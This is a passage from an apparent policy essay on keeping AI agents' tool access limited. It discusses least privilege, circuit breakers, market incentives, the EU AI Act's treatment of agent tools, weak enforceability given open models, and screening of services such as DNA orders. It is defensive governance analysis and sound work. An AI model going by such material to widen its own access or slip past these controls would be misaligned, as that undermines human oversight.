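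Narayanan and Kapoor prefer methods that engineers already use for other software. Under the principle of least privilege, for example, a system gets only the access its task requires. Codex's default sandbox is a form of this. A circuit breaker stops a system automatically when it passes a safety limit, and reversible actions let people undo its mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to be the main reason AI is kept under control, because a badly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth buying. They also expect organisations to test a system on less important work before trusting it with consequential decisions.

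OpenClaw is a problem for that expectation, because tens of thousands of people ran it, and many connected it to their own accounts, before anyone had shown that it was reliable. Careful organisations may well behave as Narayanan and Kapoor predict, but individuals can now install an agent on their own. Their essay also excludes military AI, where market forces are much less reassuring.

Developers have mostly defended gradual deployment, which treats each limit as temporary. This approach is only safe in the long run if developers are also willing to reverse earlier steps. OpenAI has done so with its browser in 2023 and its training in 2026, but in none of the eight cases did a company withdraw an action tool from customers because a newer model made it too dangerous.

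These proposals disagree about a great deal, but none of them relies on affordances staying where they are.

### Whether law could hold a limit in place

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, already takes a model's tools into account. It places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, a model falls into this class if it has high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission designates it individually using the criteria in *Annex XIII*. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory text, mentions several of these criteria, including a model's autonomy and "the tools it has access to". The Commission says tool use can be decisive in designating a model, though it describes its thinking about agents as preliminary.

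Suppose a company gives a mid-sized model tools for sending money and email. The Commission could count those tools as a reason to designate the model. The company would then have to assess and manage the risks, but it would not automatically have to remove either tool. The law uses affordances to help decide which models need closer attention, but it does not cap the affordances a model may have.

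This probably matters least for the strongest models, which are likely to qualify on their capabilities alone. It also fits poorly with how people build agents, because a model might have two tools when the Commission examines it and fifty a month later, most of them attached by other developers.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies one way to meet their duties under the EU AI Act. The Commission lists one measure and parts of several appendices in the Code's safety and security chapter as dealing with autonomous capabilities and agentic use. Companies may show compliance in other ways, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), which gives August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers. Those powers include recalling a model. The threat of a recall is much stronger than anything behind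 a company's voluntary promise, but the duty it enforces is to manage risk, which seems to leave companies free to replace one safeguard with another.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems come closer to an affordance restriction because they require human oversight. The EU had planned to apply them to areas such as employment and law enforcement from August 2026 but has postponed them to December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards that companies need were late, which shows that legal limits can also be postponed for ordinary administrative reasons.

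Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that much tougher rules would last. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they argue that countries could partly enforce nuclear weapons controls because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, while AI has no similar physical bottleneck. They estimate that openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones. Their argument concerns limits on which models companies may release. A ban on attaching certain tools might be even harder to enforce, since a scaffold is ordinary software.

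The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations reversed the restrictions. Encryption later made online banking possible, so the failure of those rules was probably fortunate. The example shows that rules on software can erode, but it doesn't show that a better-chosen rule would erode too.

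Regulation has worked better on companies that need permission to operate. Cruise, a self-driving car company, lost its licence after rolling out its cars more aggressively than its rival Waymo, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this was a big part of why it fell behind. They also argue that dangerous competition in industries such as aviation ended when regulation made companies bear the cost of poor safety. An AI company that sells to the public is a similar target for regulation, but someone who runs an open-weight model at home is not.

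For that reason, rules may last longer if they apply to the services an agent needs to do serious damage. Kapoor and Narayanan, for example, recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. An agent such as Operator may be able to reach a supplier's website, but a supplier that screens its orders can refuse a dangerous one no matter which model placed it or whether that model's developer kept its promises. Measures like this raise A₀ rather than keep A low, because a system then needs more access to cause the same harm.

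Regulators would also need to know when agents gain new kinds of access. Stein's count of payment tools was part of a trial monitoring project with the UK's financial authorities, and he suggests that other regulators could track tools in the same way. This method would still miss tools that banks and other companies build for their own use.
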